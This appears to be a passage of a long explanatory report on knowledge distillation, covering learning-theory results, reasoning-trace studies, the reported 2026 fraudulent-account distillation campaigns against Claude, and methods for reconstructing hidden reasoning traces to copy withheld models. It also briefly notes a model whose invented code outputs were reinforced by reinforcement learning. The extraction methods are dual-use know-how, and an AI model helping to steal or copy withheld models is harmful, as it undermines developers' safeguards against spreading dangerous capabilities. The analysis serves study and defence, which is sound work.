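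Menon and colleagues' argument, however, supports training on probabilities that reflect chance in the world rather than the teacher's lack of knowledge. In the first section's example, 0.61 came mostly from uncertainty about why the catalyst was failing. If carbon is the cause, the chance of success is 0.9, and a student trained on 0.61 copies the teacher's uncertainty. That improves its fidelity but not necessarily its capability. A student can also inherit a teacher's systematic errors. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) describes a statistical setting in which the student faces a different mix of questions from the teacher. In that setting, the error of a student that matches a biased teacher never falls below a fixed level.

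Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, are more sceptical about the benefit of probabilities. In their models, a student that trains on a teacher's predictions learns faster than one that trains on the true outcomes, but both reach the same final solution. The advantage disappears when outcomes are almost certain. However, in their analysis of a limited data set, the teacher has learned from the same data as the student, so its predictions contain no outside information. A withheld model may have learned from experiments that the copier has never seen, so Menon and colleagues' teacher, which knows the true probabilities, is a closer comparison. On either account, probabilities should help more in an uncertain field such as catalysis than in mathematics, where a statement with a checked proof is simply true.

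### Explanations and written theories

Explanations can reveal a model faster than its answers do. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies explanations in the form of gradients, which are lists of numbers measuring how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Developers use gradients to highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier.

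For a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation that gives the gradient reveals the whole model. In the first section's catalyst example, 0.61 was a weighted sum of this kind. A reader has the whole rule if the laboratory publishes the probability of success under each of the three theories. If it publishes only the final answers and the theories' weights, the reader needs three suitable cases to work out those probabilities.

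Milli and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, copying a network with one hidden layer takes far fewer gradients than ordinary predictions. With d inputs and h hidden units, a copier needs on the order of h log h gradients, or at least on the order of d × h predictions. For 784 inputs and 100 units, that is roughly 460 compared with 78,400, ignoring constant factors. The method searches along a line of inputs for points where the gradient jumps because a hidden unit has switched on or off. The size of the jump reveals that unit's weights. The copier has to choose the inputs, so the proof does not apply to someone who can only read published theories.

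In their main experiments, however, Milli and colleagues used randomly sampled images, which is closer to a reader's position. To reach 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network (a common design for images) needed 10 gradients or 1,000 ordinary predictions. On small colour photographs, the same kind of network needed 100 gradients or 10,000 predictions. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the copy was a ResNet-18 and the original a VGG11. Someone copying a withheld model would probably face both difficulties, because the model would be large and its design unknown.

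Some of what a scientist AI publishes would resemble a gradient, such as the statement that another unit of heat damage would lower the chance of success from 0.88 to 0.73. A written theory covers more, because it describes how the answer varies across every case it applies to. Publishing a theory is closer to publishing one part of the model. But theories in ordinary language often leave out the numbers. A student can learn from "Carbon deposits block the surface" that less carbon means more activity, but not how much more.

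*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) analyses the extreme case in which the copier has the teacher itself, including its weights. If the student can match the teacher perfectly, the number of example questions needed is on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ), regardless of the number of candidates. For 1% disagreement and a 1% risk, that is about 460, ignoring constants, compared with 694,000 for the earlier copier. The number is smaller because someone who has the teacher can look up any answer, and needs examples only to learn which questions are likely to come up. The result does not guarantee that the calculation is fast. It applies to a laboratory that distils its own model, or a thief with stolen weights, so a copier who relies on publications can't count on needing so few examples.

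A theory can still give a reader part of that advantage. If the teacher solved the noisy parity puzzle and published "the answer depends on positions 3, 17 and 58", anyone could answer every question about that puzzle without a search. They could not do the same for a puzzle with different secret positions.

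## What students have learned from other models' text

Learning theory gives exact results only for models much simpler than those in use. Large language models provide more direct evidence, because developers have trained them on one another's text since early 2023. The first careful test suggested that such copying hardly worked, but since 2025 researchers have found that it can work very well, at least on problems whose answers a computer can check.

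### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tried to copy ChatGPT a few months after its launch. They built their main dataset from ChatGPT answers that were already online, so they did not need to query the model. The dataset contained about 50,000 conversations from the sharing website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord channels. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on this text. These models are all obsolete now, but the experiment resembles learning from a published corpus because the researchers worked from a fixed collection of the teacher's public text.

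Crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good. But training on ChatGPT's text lowered scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. The larger LLaMA model fell from 20 to 15 and the smaller one from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. Adding more of the same text, up to 150 million tokens, did not improve factual knowledge, coding or problem-solving.

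The copies had mostly learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time when it answered again. The copies also adopted ChatGPT's confident tone, and crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss their errors.

Gudibande and colleagues had more success with a narrower target. They prompted ChatGPT to write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and trained on those alone. The larger LLaMA's score rose from 20 to 27, closing almost two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. A laboratory's published work on one kind of catalyst might resemble this set, because it would cover a small area densely. However, a reader of published work can't request as many examples as they want, as the researchers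 could.

### Reasoning models and small training sets

By 2025, base models were much stronger, and some teacher models wrote out a long reasoning trace before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, R1, that January, then fine-tuned smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families on R1's outputs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts the training set at about 800,000 examples.

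On its first attempt, the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model without any text from R1, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. That version scored 47.0%.

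Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that a model can learn from a tiny training set. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems, each with a reasoning trace from one of Google's Gemini models. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% (8 of 30 problems) to 50.0%, and to 56.7% (17 of 30) when they made the model reason for longer. They chose the 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool raised the score only to 36.7%, while training on the whole pool raised it to 53.3%.

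Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *LIMO*. By their measurements, training the same Qwen2.5 model on 817 carefully chosen examples raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training it instead on 100,000 worked solutions of a more conventional kind lowered the score to 6.5%.

Before these students trained on 817 problems in competition mathematics, their base model had already learned a great deal of mathematics. Ye and colleagues argue that the examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge in long, careful solutions. This result is encouraging for anyone copying a model from a base model that already contains most of what the copy needs. It is much weaker evidence that a student could learn a theory its base model has never encountered.

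Larger training sets still helped. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training data for reasoning, then trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million examples. The student scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question was one of the more effective ways to enlarge the set. QwQ-32B was their best teacher, although R1 scored higher on the tests.

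Developers now routinely distil models, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes three forms used to train that year's leading models. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text the teacher has already written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them, often word by word, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs. Someone copying a withheld model from its published text can use that model only for off-policy distillation, because the model would have to be running to score a student's attempts.

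### How a better teacher can produce a worse student

OpenThoughts' result with QwQ-32B fits a pattern that Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the student's loss, its average surprise at each token of ordinary text. A lower loss is better. In simplified form, the formula is

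student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their experiments. A bigger student or more text makes the bracket smaller and brings the student closer to the teacher.

The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student could do without a teacher. For a given student and amount of text, g rises as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first part of the sum and raises the second. For a small student, the second part can rise by more than the first falls.

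For example, suppose that three teachers have losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0, with g equal to 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. If the bracket raised to the power γ is 0.5, the students' losses are 2.6, 2.5 and 2.6, so the middle teacher is best. Now suppose a larger student halves that number to 0.25 and, to keep the example simple, leaves g unchanged. The losses become 2.5, 2.35 and 2.3, and the strongest teacher is best. (The numbers are invented, but the fitted law has this shape.)

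Busbridge and colleagues attribute the pattern to a gap in learning capacity. A strong teacher makes distinctions that a weaker student cannot represent or cannot learn, and training the student to match them makes it worse. Menon and colleagues also found that a 14-layer image classifier was a better teacher than deeper ones, but they attributed this to the deeper teachers' unreliable probabilities. Someone copying a withheld scientific model cannot switch to a more suitable teacher, but they can choose a larger base model as the student, which the law suggests would learn more from a strong teacher.

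The law describes students that saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, over billions of tokens. A copier would have less information, because published prose shows only the chosen words. Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation loses its advantage once the student has enough ordinary text to learn from. That finding would not apply to theories that only a withheld model had discovered, because ordinary text would not contain them.

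### Higher capability with low fidelity

A student can learn a great deal from a teacher without giving the same answers. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found this in image classifiers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). Their students often disagreed substantially with their teachers, even when a student had the same design as its teacher and could in principle have matched it exactly, mainly because training failed to find the matching weights. Yet some of these students classified images more accurately than their teachers, and making a student agree more closely with its teacher did not reliably make it more accurate.

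A language model can likewise copy how a teacher works without carrying out each step as well as the teacher does. *ReJump* (2025) compares several distilled models with their teachers and with the base models they started from, using mathematics problems and a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24. The distilled models had picked up their teachers' pattern of reasoning. Their individual attempts succeeded less often than the base models' attempts, but the distilled models tried more solutions, and more varied ones, before answering, so their final answers were right more often.

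A student model can have low fidelity to its teacher and still be nearly as capable. Suppose, using invented scores, that a teacher answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and distillation raises a student from 40 correct answers to 75. If the two are wrong on entirely different questions, they agree on only 55, even though the student solves nearly twice as many problems as before. A laboratory that tested a suspected copy only for agreement with its withheld model could badly underestimate the copy's capability.

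### Distillation combined with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's comparison suggested that distillation was better than reinforcement learning for small models. However, *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concluded that reinforcement learning did more to improve a model's success on a single attempt, while distillation was more efficient at widening the set of problems it could solve given many attempts.

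Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, report experiments with the same pattern. They trained small open models on the same mathematics questions with both methods. The teacher, usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had itself been through reinforcement learning, supplied one worked solution per question. The table gives the average percentage of correct first answers on three mathematics tests. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to combine the methods on models above 3 billion parameters.

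| Base model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 72.6 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 64.7 | 36.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.1 | – |
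| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.2 | 79.3 | 84.7 | – |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation on every model except Qwen2.5-Math, which tended to write computer code and then invent the code's output. The invented output was often right, so reinforcement learning strengthened this habit. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code.

The teachers probably account for much of the difference from DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek's teacher was far larger than its students and supplied hundreds of thousands of examples, while Javaheri and colleagues used a modest teacher and one solution per question. Neither experiment shows that one method is better in general.

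The two methods improve different things, and the difference is clearest when the model gets several attempts. If it has probability p of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call the average of this chance over many problems pass@k. Suppose that after reinforcement learning a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another never. Its average is 45% with one attempt and only 50% with 64. Suppose a distilled model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 5%. Its average is 27.5% with one attempt but about 98% with 64.

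Javaheri and colleagues trace the difference to what each method penalises. In distillation, the penalty becomes very large if the teacher often uses an approach that the student gives almost no probability. The student therefore spreads its probability across all the teacher's approaches, including some that it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers. A model with one reliable approach is not penalised for dropping the others, even if one of them would have solved a problem that the reliable approach can't.

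They also prove that training on text sampled from a teacher gives the same updates, on average, as training on its full probabilities, but with more noise. The proof requires the text to be a random sample of the teacher's output. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts are a selection of successes, so a student trained on them would learn to cover the approaches that survived the selection.

Distillation can prepare a student for reinforcement learning by helping it produce some correct answers to reinforce. When DeepSeek trained R1, it sampled 16 answers to each question. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer among 16 is about 1.6%, so it learns nothing from most of the computing used on that problem. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, the chance rises to about 56%.

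A copier who combines the two methods therefore needs less from a published corpus. It may be enough for the corpus to teach the student to solve hard problems occasionally rather than reliably, if the copier has the computing power for reinforcement learning and a way to check answers. In mathematics, Lean can check formal proofs automatically, but checking a prediction about a catalyst may take a laboratory experiment. Guo and colleagues found reliable rewards hard to build even for writing. Because this route rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the teacher, it can produce a capable model that is not a close copy.

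The table also suggests that the size of the benefit depends on the base model. Adding distillation before reinforcement learning raised scores by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points for the three small Qwen models, which were already strong in mathematics for their size, and by 6 to 7 points for Gemma and Llama. All the models were small by current standards and all the tests were in mathematics, so the figures could be quite different for a leading base model learning new science.

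### The campaigns of 2026

The largest known attempts to learn from another company's models relied on query access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, in some cases with help from industry partners.

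The companies chose their questions to suit the models they were building. MiniMax concentrated on coding and software tool use, while Moonshot covered a wider range, including data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against scoring guides, which could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

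In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The US agencies estimate that the six companies extracted "billions of tokens" in millions of exchanges, and they call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

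The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. If the claim is correct, it must refer to later versions of R1 and V3.

DeepSeek had responded to earlier accusations about R1. Guo and colleagues write that they trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pre-training. But they noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and they accept that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. Their statement does not address the 2026 campaigns, but it shows how published text from one model can end up in another's training data without anyone intending to copy it.

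A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai disputes the motives behind a US government memo on distillation, arguing that the government wants to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with US interests.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, did not regard distillation as a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' results, partly because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate and learn from its own attempts. He estimated that the exchanges Anthropic described contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, almost all from MiniMax and Moonshot. He thought that so much text could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he considered DeepSeek's share negligible.

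*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, draws the opposite conclusion from the same estimate. It compares that figure with the roughly 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and argues that competent companies in a highly competitive market would not invest so heavily in distillation if it were not worthwhile. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, also published the argument that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

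In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argued that distillation mainly supplies the early examples that teach a model to reason, and that its contribution is shrinking as companies do more reinforcement learning. He also noted that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, as OpenThoughts had found. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) makes a similar case. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be only a temporary setback, and that independent laboratories would suffer most.

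The agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. But Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3.

A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders don't have the companies' base models or data, and that a full-scale comparison would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The small experiments show that distillation can produce large gains, but not how much of a particular company's progress came from it. Lambert's view that it explains only part of that progress is therefore plausible but unproven.

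### What thousands of papers would lack

If a laboratory published 5,000 papers by a withheld model, each as long as the 25,000 tokens assumed earlier for OpenAI's manuscripts, the corpus would have 125 million tokens. That is about 2% of the estimate for R1's fine-tuning data and less than 0.1% of Lambert's estimate for the exchanges with Claude. It is also close to the 150 million tokens that Gudibande and colleagues used when they tried and failed to copy ChatGPT's knowledge.

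A copier's lack of control over what the text contains can be a bigger obstacle than the amount of text. Even if every solution in s1's training set had run to 10,000 tokens, the set would have contained only 10 million, far fewer than the 5,000 papers contain. But Muennighoff and colleagues had selected the questions to suit their purpose, which improved results by more than 13 percentage points compared with a random 1,000 questions. A copier can also pick the most useful papers from a corpus, but if none is at the right level for the student, it can't request an easier one.

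A paper normally gives one finished answer to each question, whereas the OpenThoughts researchers could collect 16. It also omits most of the reasoning behind the answer, which can greatly affect how well a student performs. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that a student trained on reconstructed reasoning scored 77.6% on a mathematics test, while one trained on answers and summaries alone scored 56.8%. Papers also cannot be used to grade a student's attempts, as Claude apparently was for DeepSeek.

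However, the students in s1 and LIMO were trained on problems that people had already solved, and their base models had already learned the relevant mathematics. A withheld scientific model's papers might introduce theories that no base model had learned. The success of training on 1,000 competition problems does not show how many papers a student would need before it could apply such a theory to a new case.

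## Finished explanations without the reasoning behind them

The student models in s1 and LIMO trained on long accounts of how to reach an answer. Scientific papers seldom contain such accounts. They give the result and a tidy argument for it, and leave out most of the earlier attempts.

A finished solution to the problem of factorising 8,051 might read "8,051 = 83 × 97", which anyone can check by multiplying. A reasoning trace might start with failed attempts to divide 8,051 by 3, 7 and 13. The next step might be to rewrite 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, which is a difference of two squares, 90² − 7², and so factorises as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A student that trains on the finished solution learns one fact, while the trace shows how to break the problem into parts, check each guess and drop an approach that is failing. The same method also factorises 9,991 into 97 × 103.

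Traces also make answers easier to learn. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token it writes, so a student that trains on the bare answer has to get from "8,051" to "83" almost in one step. If it can't, it has to guess among the 24 primes below 90, and it will be right with probability of about 0.04. In a trace, each step is short. If the student gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.9, it gets all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

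### Traces, rationales and answers

Even a short explanation can help a model learn. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues had a large language model write a brief rationale for each of its answers, then trained much smaller models to produce both the answers and the rationales. The smaller models needed fewer examples than models trained on answers alone, and they did not have to write a rationale when tested. The tasks were simple by current standards, such as common-sense questions and arithmetic word problems.

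Reasoning models write far longer traces, and *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* measures what a student model gains from them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher because its traces are visible. They fine-tuned two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either on R1's answers alone or on its traces and answers. They then tested the students on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), JEEBench (mathematics, physics and chemistry from India's engineering entrance exam) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

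Adding the traces to the answers raised Qwen's score from 61.0% to 72.2% on MATH500 and from 21.6% to 43.7% on JEEBench. Llama also scored higher with traces on all three tests, but by only 0.2 percentage points on LiveCodeBench.

The "answers" in this experiment were more than bare numbers. In an example about parallel vectors, the answer sets up the equations, solves them and states the result, as a short published proof would. Training on such solutions made Qwen worse than it was at the start, when it scored 71.2% on MATH500 and 28.3% on JEEBench. Training on R1's traces raised its MATH500 score only one point above the starting level, so most of their advantage over answers on that test came from not lowering the score. On JEEBench, the traces raised Qwen's score by 15 points from its starting level.

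A student can score lower after fine-tuning without having lost an ability. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a LessWrong post about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's text, describes a student that trained on an even mixture of examples labelled "mode A" and "mode B". Its performance dropped only when the prompt named mode B, where it had picked up shortcuts that matched the training text. The damage from training on finished solutions may be similarly shallow, in which case a copier could repair some of it with further training.

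### Reconstructing the missing reasoning

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a copier could replace the teacher's traces with plausible ones written by another model. They collected questions, traces and answers from an open model standing in for the teacher, and used them to train a reconstruction model. Given a question, an answer and usually a short summary of the reasoning, this model writes a full trace that could have led to the answer. They then gave it the real teacher's answers and summaries, and trained students on the traces it produced.

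The teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model whose users can see its answers and summaries but not its traces. It answered 10,000 questions from a public collection. Zhang and colleagues tried two stand-ins, R1 and a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved, as reported in the current version of the paper.

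| Training text | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Teacher's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Teacher's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Traces reconstructed from answers (R1 as stand-in) | 71.8 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 9.7 |
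| Traces reconstructed from answers and summaries (R1) | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 | 28.9 | 10.0 |
| Traces reconstructed from answers and summaries (weak stand-in) | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 | 25.6 | 10.2 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |
| Weak stand-in's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 | 22.9 | 9.1 |

Training on summaries and answers together cut Qwen's MATH500 score to 19.8%, while training on traces reconstructed from the same material raised it to 76.0%. Qwen may have learned to describe some reasoning briefly and then answer without doing any. After training on answers, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 28.9% to 0.8%. Such a steep drop probably reflects the form of its replies more than a loss of programming skill. The method worked least well for programming. Llama's LiveCodeBench score fell whatever it trained on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect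 that the style of reasoning in the reconstructed traces is better suited to mathematics.

The best evidence that Qwen learned something from GPT-5.4 mini comes from the weak stand-in. Qwen's JEEBench score fell to 19.7% when it was trained on the stand-in's own traces, but reached 31.6% when those traces were used only to train the reconstruction model. GPT-5.4 mini's answers must have supplied much of the difference. However, none of the training conditions used correct solutions written by people, so the experiment can't show whether a good textbook would have worked as well.

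With R1 as the stand-in, GPT-5.4 mini contributed little. Compared with training on the reconstructed traces, training on R1's own traces worked equally well for Qwen on JEEBench and better for Llama on both MATH500 and JEEBench. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests (91.6% against 91.4% on MATH500, for example), so a copier who can download it has little reason to reconstruct anything. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to be most useful when the teacher is much stronger than any open model, as it would be for someone copying a withheld scientific AI.

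The benefit also varies with the teacher. In the paper's first version, from March 2026, the teacher was GPT-5 mini, and Qwen scored 56.8% on MATH500 with answers and summaries and 77.6% with reconstructed traces. In the current version, the score with reconstructed traces is close to what it was, but the gap between the two methods has nearly tripled, almost entirely because the score with answers and summaries fell to 19.8%.

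Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to R1, hiding its traces from the reconstruction model so they could compare the reconstructed traces with the real ones. With the weak stand-in, traces reconstructed from answers and summaries brought Qwen to 36.3% on JEEBench. That is two thirds of the way from the score with answers alone (21.6%) to the score with R1's real traces (43.7%). Without the summaries, Qwen reached 29.7%, a little over a third of the way.

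In a few cases, training on reconstructed traces worked better than training on the originals. When R1 reconstructed its own traces, the reconstructions brought Qwen to 74.4% on MATH500, compared with 72.2% for the real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that R1's backtracking and dead ends are noise to a student, and that a model that already has the answer writes a cleaner path to it. But the evidence is thin. The gap is 11 problems out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about two percentage points. On JEEBench, the real traces did better by more than six points.

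### Reconstruction at research level

The reconstruction model needs only questions, correct answers and preferably summaries. The method works the same whether a copier requested the answers or found them in a journal, so a copier could use it on a published corpus without contacting the teacher. Rewording the teacher's traces to make them less useful for training students would not affect the method either, because it never uses those traces.

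Zhang and colleagues, however, chose their questions and had thousands of them. When they used 5,000 questions instead of 10,000, Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH500, lower than before training. With 15,000, it scored 80.8%. OpenAI's October release has 372 families of results, each far longer than a competition problem, and nobody can add easier results as intermediate steps between them.

The difficulty of the material is probably a bigger obstacle. Bayes' rule shows what the reconstruction model is trying to learn:

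P(trace | question, answer) ∝ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and both probabilities on the right describe the stand-in. An ideal reconstruction model would therefore write the kind of trace that the stand-in writes when it reaches the given answer. If the stand-in solves a problem one time in ten, such traces exist and the model can learn from them. If the stand-in would never find the answer, the product on the right is zero for every trace, so the probability on the left is undefined and the reconstruction model has to extrapolate from easier problems.

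Reconstruction seems to work a little beyond what the stand-in model can solve. The weak stand-in solves only 32.6% of JEEBench, yet reconstruction models trained on its traces helped Qwen with the exam's problems. But the exam covers standard material that both models had almost certainly seen in earlier training. A theory that only a withheld model has found would be much further from anything the stand-in could produce.

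A proof may depend on choosing the right construction from a million candidates. The reconstruction model is given that construction in the published proof, so it can write "let's try this one" and continue smoothly. A student model trained on this trace is shown a good construction at the right moment, but not how to find one. On a new theorem, without a proof to consult, the student may propose a construction just as confidently, with no better than a random chance of being right.

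The amount of missing text is also much larger. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens and the summaries about 430, a ratio of 14 to 1. For OpenAI's October manuscripts, at 25,000 tokens each, Leech and colleagues' rough conversion implies a ratio of between 40 and 800 to 1. A copier would not need all of that text, but would have to know which parts were worth restoring.

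A reconstructed trace can also contain a false step and still arrive at the right answer, because the answer was given in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest filtering traces by running code or using mathematical tools. In mathematics, Lean can check the logic of each formal step, but it cannot check whether an account of how to find the proof would help anyone find another. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking an explanation of why a catalyst fails, and a wrong explanation may sound as plausible as a right one.

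Published proofs skip steps that experts find obvious, and a model that reconstructs those steps could still make the proofs easier for a student to learn. The student might then apply a published theorem to a new case, even without being able to discover the next theorem.

### OpenAI's comparison of traces and visible text

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes the company's own experiment on hidden reasoning. Each training run began with the same pretrained student. Some students learned from what users can see: final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools. Others were given the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The training tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI wanted to know how much more cyberattack ability students would gain from the traces.

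OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* gives the fullest press account of the results. After supervised fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better than the student that had seen only the visible text. After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested, and did worse with less.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that this limit applied to the computing a student could use while answering, and that the further training was reinforcement learning. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes the students with exact traces as ahead after both stages and does not mention the reversal. Asianet Newsable reports an advantage specifically at higher budgets, which fits OKDiario's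 version better than O’Shei's.

A student trained on exact traces probably writes longer reasoning. If it needs 20,000 tokens and the limit is 5,000, it may never reach an answer, while a terser student does. That would explain the reversal, but it is only a guess. Reinforcement learning could also have narrowed the gap, because it lets a student develop its own reasoning from whatever it learned from the teacher's text.

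According to OKDiario, OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack abilities. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells access to its models but hides their reasoning from customers, and a safety reason helps it defend that secrecy. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

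The study was internal, and the three outside accounts don't give scores, the number of training examples or the student's size. They show which student did better, but not by how much. They also don't compare either student with the same model before it learned from the teacher. For a published corpus, that comparison is the important one, because it would show how much a student learns from visible text without any traces. Even the weaker condition gave the student more information than a collection of papers would, because it included the teacher's interactions with tools, which show some of the steps between question and answer.

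The results suggest that withholding reasoning traces slows copying less than the fine-tuning scores alone imply. A student that had never seen the teacher's reasoning could overtake one that had, at least when both had to answer with little compute.

### What each kind of published item is likely to teach

A bare prediction reveals the least about method. "Burning off will restore this catalyst: 0.61" gives a student model the right output for one case and, with enough similar predictions, for neighbouring cases. It doesn't show that 0.61 is an average over three theories. A copier could still train on it by letting the student reason in its own way and rewarding attempts that end near 0.61.

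A student can use a theory to work out answers that the laboratory never published. For example, if the theory is that a catalyst fails because carbon deposits block its surface, the student can infer that a catalyst never exposed to carbon must be failing for another reason. But a theory alone teaches little about how to find theories, because it omits the rivals and the observations that counted against them. Publishing the rivals, with the weight given to each, would give the student an example of how to compare theories, but not of how to think of them.

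Proofs contain the logic in full, and a student with a strong base model can learn techniques from them. But they are also the closest match to the finished solutions that lowered Qwen's scores. Conventional worked solutions also lowered scores in LIMO. Proofs are probably more useful for reconstruction than as text to imitate, if the reconstruction model can follow the mathematics.

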